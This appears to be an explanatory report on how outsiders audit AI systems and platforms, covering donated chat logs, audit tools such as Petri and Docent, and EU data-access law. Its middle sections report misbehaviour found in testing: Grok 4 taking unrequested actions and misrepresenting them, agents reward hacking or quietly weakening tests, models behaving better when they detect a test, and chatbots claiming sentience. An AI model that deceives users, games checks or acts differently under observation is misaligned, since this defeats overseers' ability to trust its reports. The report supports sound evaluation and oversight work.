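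The last step is weighting, which means counting some donors more and others less so that the sample matches the population. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella present their figures as a description of their donors, two thirds of whom are men, not of whole countries. Couto and Garimella (2024), in *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation*, weighted their sample of 1,261 American donors because it included too many women and too few people aged 18 to 24. The donors shared lists of the Facebook pages and groups they followed, and the weighted estimate was that about 17% of the content from these sources was political. This describes what the donors could have seen, because nobody recorded which posts Facebook put in their feeds.

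### What donated chats have revealed

Donated chat histories can reveal slow changes that a test over a few days would miss. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people $5 each for their ChatGPT histories and received about 138,000 conversations. After OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%.

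Most participants had presumably written most of these messages before they heard of the study, so the study could not have influenced those messages. Karnam and colleagues compared the participants with heavy users of WildChat, a public collection gathered through a chatbot whose users knew that others would read their conversations. The participants averaged 6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 2.6 for the WildChat users. Some of that gap may come from WildChat's different interface.

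Changes over time are hard to attribute to the model, though. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's health conversations, the high-risk share rose with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. Newer models may give worse advice, but people may also have started to ask harder questions. Conversation length could matter too, because each conversation took the score of its worst reply, so longer ones had more chances to be rated high-risk. An auditor would have to put the same questions to the old and new models to separate these explanations.

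Donation can also reach rare cases that a random sample would mostly miss. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Moore and colleagues sought out people who reported harm and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so these percentages describe such conversations but can't show how common they are.

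Auditors can also use logs to correct what people say about themselves. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 US users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but of the 237 who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a model classified as companionship. The true gap is probably smaller, because people can have one such conversation without companionship being their main reason for using the service, and about four fifths of those surveyed did not donate chats.

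### Selection bias and weighting

People who donate their data are rarely typical users. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% said they were willing to donate, but only a third of those succeeded. Those who trusted researchers were more likely to complete the donation.

People who use a chatbot every day have more chances to receive a bad answer. About a fifth of the health conversations in the four-country study were high-risk, but in every country more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk reply.

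Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a chatbot's users received unsafe health advice last month. She has 1,000 donors, and 600 of them are heavy users, compared with only 20% of all users.

| Group | Share of all users | Donors | Donors who received unsafe advice | Weight of each donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20% | 600 | 300 (50%) | 20% ÷ 60% = 1/3 |
| Light users | 80% | 400 | 40 (10%) | 80% ÷ 40% = 2 |

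The raw estimate is 340 out of 1,000, or 34%. To weight it, she divides each group's share of all users by its share of the donors, then multiplies the group's count by the result. The 300 heavy users then count as 100 and the 40 light users as 80, which makes 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. The raw estimate was nearly twice as high because heavy users' share of the panel was three times their share of all users.

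The correction is accurate only if heavy users really make up 20% of all users. If the true share were 30%, the estimate would be 22%. Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz (2025) designed *nonprobsvy*, a software package for samples like this one, for analysts who have either figures for the whole population or a random sample to compare with. A census provides ages and sexes, but often only the company knows what share of its users are heavy users.

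Weighting also assumes that the donors in each group resemble the people in that group who did not donate. Light users may have donated because a bad answer frightened them, and the true rate among all light users may be 5%. The true overall rate would then be 14%, and the donated data would not reveal the mistake. The bias could also run the other way if people with the most embarrassing conversations chose not to donate them.

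Weighting also can't make up for people who are missing altogether. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so they had no light users to count more heavily. Conversations can be missing too. The 145 donated companion-chatbot transcripts analysed in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) came from a set of 553 that users had chosen themselves. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), 36 students handed over their whole accounts, which avoids that selection, although a student could still have deleted a conversation before exporting.

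Weighting also does not correct errors in classifying the conversations. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the software that flagged conversations in which users expressed themselves, a human reader agreed with only 35% of its flags. They treat the resulting share of such conversations as an upper limit.

### Other people in donated chats

A donor can't consent on behalf of other people she discussed with ChatGPT, such as a sister going through a divorce. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, participants worried more about privacy when they asked chatbots for relationship advice, partly because the other person had not consented. Removing names may not protect them, since a workplace and an illness can be enough to identify someone. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that no automatic method reliably removes what donors write about other people.

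One answer is to collect less data. Zhao and colleagues describe Dona, a tool for donating data from messaging apps, which keeps the text in the donor's browser and sends researchers only details such as the time and length of each message. Researchers can then study who writes to whom and how often, but not whether a message is kind or cruel. This isn't enough for an audit of a chatbot's advice, which requires the text itself.

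Researchers who need the text of conversations can limit how long they keep it and who reads it. For *Value Faces* (2026), a study of conversations between people, software replaced everyone's name with a generic label, a model rated the messages, and the researchers kept only the numerical ratings. Moore and colleagues received some of their logs from a non-profit, the Human Line Project, which had the identifying details removed first. The students' logs aren't linked to the students who donated them. This protects the donors, but presumably also means that a student who changes her mind can't have her log found and deleted.

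Protecting donors' privacy makes an audit harder for others to check. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did not publish the donated conversations, because details of someone's life over several years can identify them even without a name. They released the label for each conversation, along with the donor's age, gender and country. Anyone can use these to rerun the statistics, but a researcher who wants to check a label against the conversation must belong to an academic institution, apply for access to part of the collection and sign an agreement not to identify anyone in it.

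## The tools auditors use and the ones they must build

Outside auditors often write their own software, as The Markup did for its Facebook panel and Morosini and colleagues did for their automated accounts on X. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, set up its Open Source Audit Tooling project to find out which tools auditors had and which they lacked. Mozilla described audits at the time as "surprisingly ad hoc", with little funding and little contact between teams. Deb Raji, a co-author of *Outsider Oversight*, led the project.

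The project's researchers interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems, including journalists, government staff, company employees and members of civil-society groups. They also catalogued 435 audit tools, including software and documents such as checklists, and sorted them by the audit stage they support.

| Stage | Tools | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding harms | 45 | Choosing systems and harms to investigate | AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures |
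| Setting standards | 194 | Deciding what counts as acceptable behaviour | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist |
| Access through the operator | 13 | Controlled use of a company's model or data | Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, for sharing data on discrimination |
| Independent data collection | 43 | Recording what a system does to its users | Selenium, which operates a web browser automatically |
| Measuring performance | 126 | Calculating accuracy or fairness, or explaining outputs | Fairlearn, a fairness toolkit |
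| Communicating results | 2 | Presenting findings to a wider audience | Google's Facets, which draws charts of datasets |
| Advocacy | 14 | Organising a response to a harm | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, for people fighting automated benefit cuts |

Nearly three quarters of the tools are for setting standards or measuring performance. That is about five times as many as for finding harms, communicating results and advocacy combined. (The counts add up to 437, presumably because a tool or two appears under more than one stage.)

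Auditors are less well supplied with standards than the raw counts suggest. In an earlier count of 390 tools, 75 of the standards "tools" were statements of principles or similar documents, and only 8% of the standards category included any code or data. A statement of principles is much easier to produce than a working data-collection program. Several interviewees still found the existing frameworks too vague to apply, and one wanted guidance on the parts of an audit unrelated to fairness.

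The researchers found two tools for communicating results and no public registry of audit reports. The shortage of tools may be less serious than it looks, because an auditor can write up her findings in an ordinary word processor, but that doesn't replace a registry.

The shortage of tools for finding harms seems more serious, because an outside auditor may not even know where a company or agency is using AI. Incident databases mostly record harms after they have happened, often from second-hand reports. Another approach is to reward people for finding problems, as Twitter did for harmful biases in its image-cropping software. Such rewards can uncover faults that the company's own staff would not think to look for, but the company has to choose to open the system to the public.

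The researchers found no tools made for cleaning and organising audit data, though this can take most of an auditor's time. One government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was understanding tables and columns and turning them into meaningful measures.

Even where tools are plentiful, they may test the wrong thing. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* (2025), which draws on the same interviews, criticises evaluation tools that use one language and ignore the setting in which people use a system. Tests in six languages showed that language models' performance varied considerably by language, which an auditor who ran only the English tests would have missed.

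### Why auditors adapt tools or write their own

Existing tools are usually too general for an auditor's question. Selenium can open a web page and click on it, but it has no built-in way to identify adverts or classify them as political, so the auditor has to write that part. One interviewee, a journalist, said templates for such programs exist but auditors almost always have to customise them. Another said trying to use existing tools would only complicate the work.

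Companies can also change the terms of the tools they run or withdraw them. One interviewee pointed to Reddit and Twitter, which began charging high prices for the interfaces that researchers had used to collect posts. Before granting access, some companies ask auditors what they plan to test, which gives the companies time to prepare. In the earlier count, for-profit firms had built three quarters of the tools for access through the operator but only 19% of the tools for independent data collection.

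Some auditors also distrust the methods built into popular tools. The most popular performance tool found on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. Official guidance often recommends such tools, but critics warn that SHAP's figures are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a decision was fair. Even with a sound tool, an auditor can measure how accurately software predicts "criminality" without asking whether anyone should be predicting it.

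Control over the tool can matter inside a company too. One internal auditor said that their team's findings carried weight partly because the team had built the testing infrastructure, so nobody could go elsewhere for a different answer. That is a good reason for an internal team to build its own tool, but readers have less reason to trust results from a test that nobody else can run and check for mistakes.

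### The parts of a collection tool

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a social network shows the same job adverts to men and women. She sets up 40 accounts, half male and half female, and plans for each to visit the site four times a day for 30 days. That makes 4,800 visits, far too many to do by hand.

**Accounts or keys.** The tool needs accounts to access the product as users do. To test a model through a programming interface, it would instead need a key, a kind of password that identifies the customer. The site may lock an account, and the provider may cancel a key or raise its price. The auditor should record when each account was unavailable and keep a few spare accounts set up in the same way and at the same time as the others.

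**The scheduler** starts each visit, taking the accounts in random order within each time slot. It can fail if the computer restarts overnight, so it should log missed visits as well as completed ones.

**The collector** opens the page, scrolls down and saves what loads. It may save the wrong thing, such as a cookie notice or a CAPTCHA, without producing an error. It may also miss adverts that load only after prolonged scrolling. A screenshot of each visit makes these failures fairly easy to spot.

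**The parser** extracts the advertiser, job title and position of each advert from the saved page. It relies on details of the page's code, such as the label attached to each advert, which the site can change at any time. A parser that keeps running and reports zero adverts is much worse than one that crashes, because zero is a plausible result. Sites often try out a new design on some accounts first. If the parser can't read the new design and more of the men's accounts happen to get it, the tool will wrongly report that men see fewer job adverts. The parser should record "could not read the page" separately from "no adverts", and the auditor should test it every day on a page whose contents she knows.

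**The raw archive** holds each page as the collector received it, before parsing. Each file needs a record of the time, the account and the tool version, as well as a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. An auditor who keeps both the files and the hashes could alter a file and calculate a new hash, so she should deposit the hashes with someone else on the day of collection. She can then show that the files haven't changed since, but not that the pages were genuine in the first place. The archive can also fail because of practical problems, such as a full disk or a missing time zone.

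**Labelling** means sorting the adverts into categories, such as well-paid and badly paid jobs. People disagree about borderline cases, and a language model may apply different standards after an update. The auditor should therefore label the adverts in random order, have a person check some of the labels, and store them separately from the raw pages so that she can redo them.

The auditor should average each account's results across its visits and compare the two groups using these 40 averages, because repeated visits by one account are not independent. She should also check whether missing visits are more common in one group.

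### What upkeep costs and who pays

Suppose the site changes its design on day 12 and the auditor notices three days later, after the tool has made another 480 visits, a tenth of the planned total. If the change broke only the parser, she can repair it and run it again on the saved pages, losing only her time. If it broke the collector, the data are lost, because she can't go back and see what the site would have shown those accounts. This is a strong argument for saving whole pages, even though they take up more space and may contain personal information she doesn't need.

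The journalist who described customising templates said that collection programs "break all the time" and take a huge amount of work to keep running. The interviews took place before February 2024, and coding agents can now do much of the repair, so it probably takes people less work today. Someone still has to notice the fault, work out which data it affected and check the repair.

At the time of the interviews, auditors mostly bore this cost. Interviewees asked for funders willing to pay for maintenance over several years, and one suggested giving tools expiry dates so that nobody would rely on an abandoned one. An expiry date would prevent some bad audits, but it wouldn't keep a tool working. The project's researchers proposed that foundations and the governments that write audit laws set money aside for tools, and that organisations such as the Linux Foundation, which already hosts several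 open-source ones, help maintain them. A shared tool spreads the cost of a repair over all its users, but it helps only auditors whose targets are similar enough.

### Inspect and tests that many auditors can run

Auditors can share tools more easily for language models than for websites, because nearly all language models take in text and return text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, develops Inspect, an open-source framework for testing language models. The auditor supplies a set of tasks, a model, a procedure for attempting the tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. For an AI agent, which can take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, the procedure also specifies which tools it may use. Inspect returns the scores and a log of each attempt. The auditor can then run the same test on another company's model by changing little more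 than the model's name.

Inspect does part of the work of the scheduler, collector and archive, but auditors still have to choose a good question. No single figure can describe its accuracy, because the accuracy of a result depends on the tasks and the scoring rule, and a badly chosen rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

A score also may not show how an agent got it. The UK AI Security Institute usually reports average pass rates, but warns that they can obscure important nuances when used on their own. An agent may fail because the task was too hard, a tool was broken, or the agent refused to try. To tell these apart, someone has to read the transcript, which records the agent's instructions, messages, actions and results. The institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its recent tests, each dozens of pages long, so the collection probably exceeds 150,000 pages.

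### Petri and AI agents as auditors

Writing realistic test conversations by hand is slow, especially ones with many turns. In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, an open-source tool that gives much of this work to other AI models. Anthropic built it on Inspect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic says a researcher can use Petri to test an idea about a model's behaviour with only minutes of hands-on work.

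The researcher gives Petri a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. For example, the instruction might describe a scenario in which the model under test receives private information that could clear someone of an accusation. An "auditor" model then plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the model uses, and adapts the conversation to the replies. A "judge" model reads the finished transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 for each of several traits, such as deceiving the user or cooperating with harmful requests, and the researcher receives both the transcripts and the scores.

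The first release of Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, came with 111 seed instructions. *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 and ran each one once with two auditor models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts for every model tested. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out best overall. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users. In its transcripts, it repeatedly did something nobody had asked for and then misrepresented what it had done.

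The scores allow comparisons between models, but they don't estimate how often users encounter the behaviour. Anthropic says the absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seed instructions that could provoke a behaviour. A model will lie more often if half of the scenarios tempt it to lie than if only a tenth do. The published error bars show the statistical uncertainty in the average scores, but not whether a judge's idea of deception matches a careful person's.

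Another problem is that models can often detect that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Anthropic tried to make the scenarios more realistic by rewriting the seed instructions and by having a separate model check each of the auditor's messages and send back any that looked implausible for rewriting. It measured success by how often the model under test wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. For Claude models, the median relative fall was 21.7% with the new instructions alone, 37.2% with the checking model alone and 47.3% with both. A fall of 47.3% would reduce a rate of 40% to about 21%, so models would still recognise many tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how far the changes reduced that.

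Rates of bad behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models after these changes, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the earlier results did not depend heavily on the cues Anthropic removed. But several models became less likely to take drastic action on their own initiative. The transcripts suggest that some of them missed the opportunity, which the more realistic scenarios had hidden among ordinary material. A low score can therefore mean either that a model saw an opportunity to act and did not take it, or that it never noticed one.

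The third version of Petri, released in May 2026, includes an add-on called Dish, which can run a test with the hidden instructions and surrounding software that a company uses in its real product. This would bring the test closer to the deployed system, but an outside auditor can do it only if the company has published those parts or agrees to share them. Anthropic says that the UK AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The institute's use of Petri is better evidence that the tool is useful to outsiders than Anthropic's own use, though a government institute has more staff and computing power than most auditors.

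AI agents can question models, and they can also operate websites, as they did in the audit of X. In both cases the agent becomes part of the measuring instrument. If an auditor replaces it with a newer model partway through, they can't be sure whether a change in the results comes from the system under test or from the new agent.

### Docent and other tools for reading transcripts

Auditors then have to read the output of these tests. According to Transluce, a non-profit research lab, a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words and fragments of words). Transluce's tool Docent uses language models to search these transcripts. The uses listed in Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* include finding the causes of an agent's failures and catching "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

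An auditor loads the transcripts into Docent and writes a rubric, a description of the behaviour she is looking for. A model applies the rubric to each transcript separately, and another step can group the results into common patterns. She can also label transcripts by hand, count results with database queries and export the data. Transluce has added a way to lay out an investigation as a sequence of steps, with the inputs, prompts and outputs of each (*Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026). This makes it much easier for a second person to find where an analysis went wrong.

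The UK AI Security Institute has its own open-source tool for analysing transcripts, and its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains how to use it step by step. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, built a tool to catch agents cheating in its tests. CAISI gives several reviewer models the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model flags any cheating, with reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI then combines the reviews, and its published results count only detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

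The message numbers are particularly useful because a person can go straight to the passage and check whether the model was right. The confidence scores need more caution, since a score of 8 shouldn't be taken to mean that the reviewer is right 80% of the time unless someone has checked. Moving the threshold from 5 to 7 could also change the reported amount of cheating even if the agents behaved the same, so an auditor should publish the threshold with the count.

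None of these tools has a single error rate that an auditor can apply to her own work, so she has to measure the rate for each behaviour. A model may reliably spot an agent that copies an answer from the internet but often miss one that quietly weakens a test. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said that reliable transcript review still needed further tools and good practice.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 transcripts, and agents cheated in 100 of them. Her tool flags 200 transcripts, of which 80 contain cheating. By reading all 200 she can remove the 120 false alarms, but she will not learn about the 20 cases the tool missed. Those are scattered among 9,800 unflagged transcripts, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about one. She can estimate how often the tool misses cheating with less reading if she adds transcripts in which she knows the agent cheated and counts how many the tool flags.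 This works only if the planted cases resemble the real ones, and the cases she thinks of planting are probably easier to detect.

### Tools made by companies under audit

Anthropic sells models that outside auditors examine, and it also created Petri, one of the main tools for examining them. It chose the situations Petri first included and the traits the judges would score. In Anthropic's comparison for version 2.0, an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model ranked highest, and the same two companies had supplied both auditor models and two of the three judges. The top models may have behaved better than the others, but language models may also favour answers that resemble their own, so there is good reason to repeat the comparison with other judges.

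Petri is open source, so anyone can read the code, find a scenario that favours one company's model, add harder ones, replace the judges and publish a different ranking. This is much better than having to trust a company's private test. But the models that do the auditing and judging are harder to check. Their weights are secret, the companies can change or withdraw them, and reading Petri's code doesn't show why a judge gave a particular score. Independent organisations depend on such models too. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, relied on an OpenAI model to read transcripts. An auditor can instead use a downloadable model as a judge and keep a copy so that others can repeat the scoring, though that model may be less capable.

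Anthropic has partly met the objection by giving up control of Petri. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported on 8 May that Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit that specialises in AI evaluation, had taken over the tool's development. Anthropic said the move would help people across the industry see Petri's results as neutral. The transfer should make it harder for any one company to steer future versions, if Meridian Labs can pay for the upkeep without depending on the companies whose models it tests.

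If test scenarios are public, a company can train its next model to behave well in them. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the public code with her own scenarios and keeping them secret until the test is over.

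## Data that operators must hand over by law

An auditor who scrapes a site or collects volunteers' records gets only what the system shows its users. She needs the operator to hand over anything else, such as the company's own experiments, the posts that users reported, or the data behind a welfare claimant's risk score. In Europe, the law sometimes requires operators to do this, but their duties vary with the system, and some duties are only to give data to regulators.

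### Public data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on "very large" online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, pay for yearly independent audits and, under Article 40, give researchers access to data. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and human rights (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

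Article 40 has separate rules for data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, and data that only the company can see. Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. The platform must then give them access "without undue delay", though the law sets no fixed deadline.

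A platform that decides who may study it can shut researchers out, and X is the best-documented example. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, attribute €40 million of it to obstructing researchers. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees worked part-time on the requests. It often asked applicants for more detail on one point and then rejected them on another. X sold the same data to anyone who paid at least $5,000 a month.

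The Commission also rejected several of X's reasons for refusing applicants. Applicants for public data don't need to belong to an institution or live in the EU. A project can cover elections in several countries, as long as it helps explain risks within the EU.

The part of the decision on scraping is probably the most useful to auditors. The Commission held that X cannot use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping public data, and that these researchers can start without asking permission. X could still block a scraper it detects until the researcher shows that she is eligible.

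X had 90 working days to fix the problems with researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission accepted X's proposed measures on 15 July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026). X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine. The share of researchers' access requests that X accepts over the next year will be better evidence of whether the fine worked than the measures X has promised.

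Other platforms apply the same rule very differently. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarises a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that they even disagree about which data are public. It also reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. But *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the interface that TikTok gives researchers as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". The Commission has reached a preliminary view that TikTok and Meta also fall short on researcher access, which Meta denies.

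### Non-public data for vetted researchers

Since late October 2025, researchers have also been able to request data that only the company can see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of such data. The examples include records of what individual users saw and did, the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations, logs of changes to its moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a feature.

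The A/B tests could be especially valuable because they would give an auditor a controlled comparison between real users. A company typically assigns users to each version at random, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the feature being tested caused it. But the auditor can't choose what the company tested.

Applicants must belong to a research organisation, which in practice mostly means a university. This excludes most of the journalists and campaign groups whose audits appear in earlier sections. Hartmann and colleagues argued that investigative journalists and non-governmental organisations should also have access.

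Researchers applying for data must each show that they are affiliated and independent of commercial interests, and they must disclose who funds the project. They must also describe the data, explain why the project needs them and for how long, identify the privacy and security risks, and explain how they will reduce those risks. They must commit to publishing their results free of charge. Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data to help applicants work out what exists. Researchers may also request data that are not listed, which matters because the catalogues are, in Weller's judgement, still highly superficial.

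The decision rests with a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. A researcher can apply through the one in her own country, but the one where the platform has its EU base decides. For most large platforms that is Coimisiún na Meán, in Ireland. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which states what the platform must provide, how, and by what date. The Act and the delegated regulation set these time limits:

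| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a reasoned request or refuse the application | Regulator | 80 working days, longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Regulator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation if it disagrees | Platform | 5 working days |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Platform and regulator | 20 working days |
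| Finish the mediation | Mediator | 40 working days |

A platform that used every step could keep a researcher waiting for nearly eight months from the day she applied, if access were withheld until the outcome. It can also go to court, and the law firm Matheson notes that it may need to use Irish appeal routes if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all.

A platform can ask for changes to a data request on only two grounds: it doesn't have access to the data, perhaps because they are encrypted, or handing them over would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The platform pays for any mediation, and the regulator doesn't have to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands.

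The regulator also decides how the researcher receives the data. The platform may send her a copy, or she may have to work in a secure environment, where she can analyse the data but not take them away. The operator of that environment must log who accesses which data and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform must supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks, and may not restrict standard analytical tools unless the restriction is in the reasoned request.

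### What happened to the first requests

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the day the online portal opened, 28 October 2025. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request included some public posts that TikTok's interface did not reliably provide, reported content, and internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that the application failed five of the seven criteria.

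The applicants had not proved they were eligible researchers, although they worked full-time at universities. They had submitted documents in a language that was not one of the Irish authority's official languages. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to govern the decision, but the Dutch assessment was only a non-binding opinion. The regulator also found too little detail on security, independence from commercial interests, and why they needed the data for the period requested.

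Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, when it was a legal request that someone could challenge in court, and they advise others to involve their university's lawyers and data-protection staff from the start. Their team got this wrong even though two members had taken part in an official pilot of the scheme, so a small research group without its own legal department has little chance of getting it right.

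Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. According to Weller, regulators had still not approved any requests by mid-September, partly because applicants were inexperienced and partly because the queue falls largely on one Irish regulator. By then, almost eleven months after the route opened, it had apparently not supplied data for any audit.

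### A chatbot under the Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot on the list (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The Act has no category for chatbots, but the Commission counts ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web to answer a question. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

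Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so the public-data route will probably be of limited use, and an auditor would usually need the vetted route. She could, for example, request data on how often a safety filter was applied in conversations about self-harm before and after an update. The examples in the delegated regulation are all records of this general kind and don't include model weights. Article 40 doesn't cover a chatbot that is neither designated nor part of a designated service, whatever its risks.

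### What the AI Act gives regulators

Article 40 does not help someone auditing a hiring product like Humantic AI, which is far below the threshold of 45 million users. The EU's AI Act does cover such software. It classes many systems used in hiring and welfare decisions as "high-risk" and gives national regulators strong powers to examine them.

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, a regulator can get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its developer used for training and testing, remotely if appropriate. The regulator can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements and if tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain the documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation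 is not enough, they can ask the regulator to organise a test of the system.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the powers belong to the Commission and its AI Office. They can request documents and then evaluate a model themselves if the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

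These powers start at different times. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. The Act originally set the same date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying those rules to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Regulators may therefore have to wait beyond August 2026 to demand a hiring company's training data.

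Independent researchers get almost none of this data. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but researchers have no right to the content itself. Hartmann and colleagues call the lack of data access for researchers and civil society a regulatory gap and propose closing it at least for high-risk systems. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, but they work on the Commission's question and under its confidentiality rules. The public may still benefit if regulators use their powers well, but outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a regulator has examined a system and found nothing wrong or has never examined it.

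### Freedom of information and Rotterdam's welfare model

When a public body runs the system, anyone can submit a freedom-of-information request. The requester describes the documents she wants, and the body must release them or give a legal reason for withholding them. Common reasons include protecting personal data, protecting a supplier's trade secrets and avoiding helping people evade an investigation. She can appeal a refusal and eventually go to court. Private companies are generally outside these laws, though a public body may hold documents about software it bought.

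Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, used this method to examine a system that Rotterdam ran from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for possible fraud. The city first released material such as the list of variables and its own evaluations, and handed over the model itself only when it faced a possible court case. Lighthouse Reports also obtained the training data, which covered 12,707 earlier investigations, and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

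The model calculated a risk score for each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 315 pieces of information, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions. The journalists could not have tested it from outside, because no website let claimants enter their details and see a score. With the model on their own computers, they could run matched-pair tests on any of the 315 details, without rate limits or updates partway through.

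Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise a person's score. Hartmann and colleagues cite Rotterdam as a case of bias against immigrants. The language variables could produce such bias even though place of birth is not an input to the model.

The journalists needed the training data to build realistic people for their experiments, because a model will score any combination of details, including ones that match no real person. The data also let them look for groups with too few examples for the model to learn from. But the city had already chosen to investigate the 12,707 people in the data, so they were not a random sample of recipients. The experiments are strong evidence of how the model treated a given person, but weaker evidence of how many people in each group it flagged.

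The case is encouraging but unusual, since most of the authorities Lighthouse Reports approached across Europe released much less. Rotterdam had also suspended the system in 2021, so the findings came too late for the people the system had already selected. An auditor who wants to stop a harmful system can't rely on a process that may take a year or more and end in court.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

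Platforms have resisted data access partly on the grounds that researchers might be careless with sensitive data. The risk is real, as the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users that an academic had collected through a quiz app. The privacy objection is much weaker for public posts, particularly when the platform sells those same posts.

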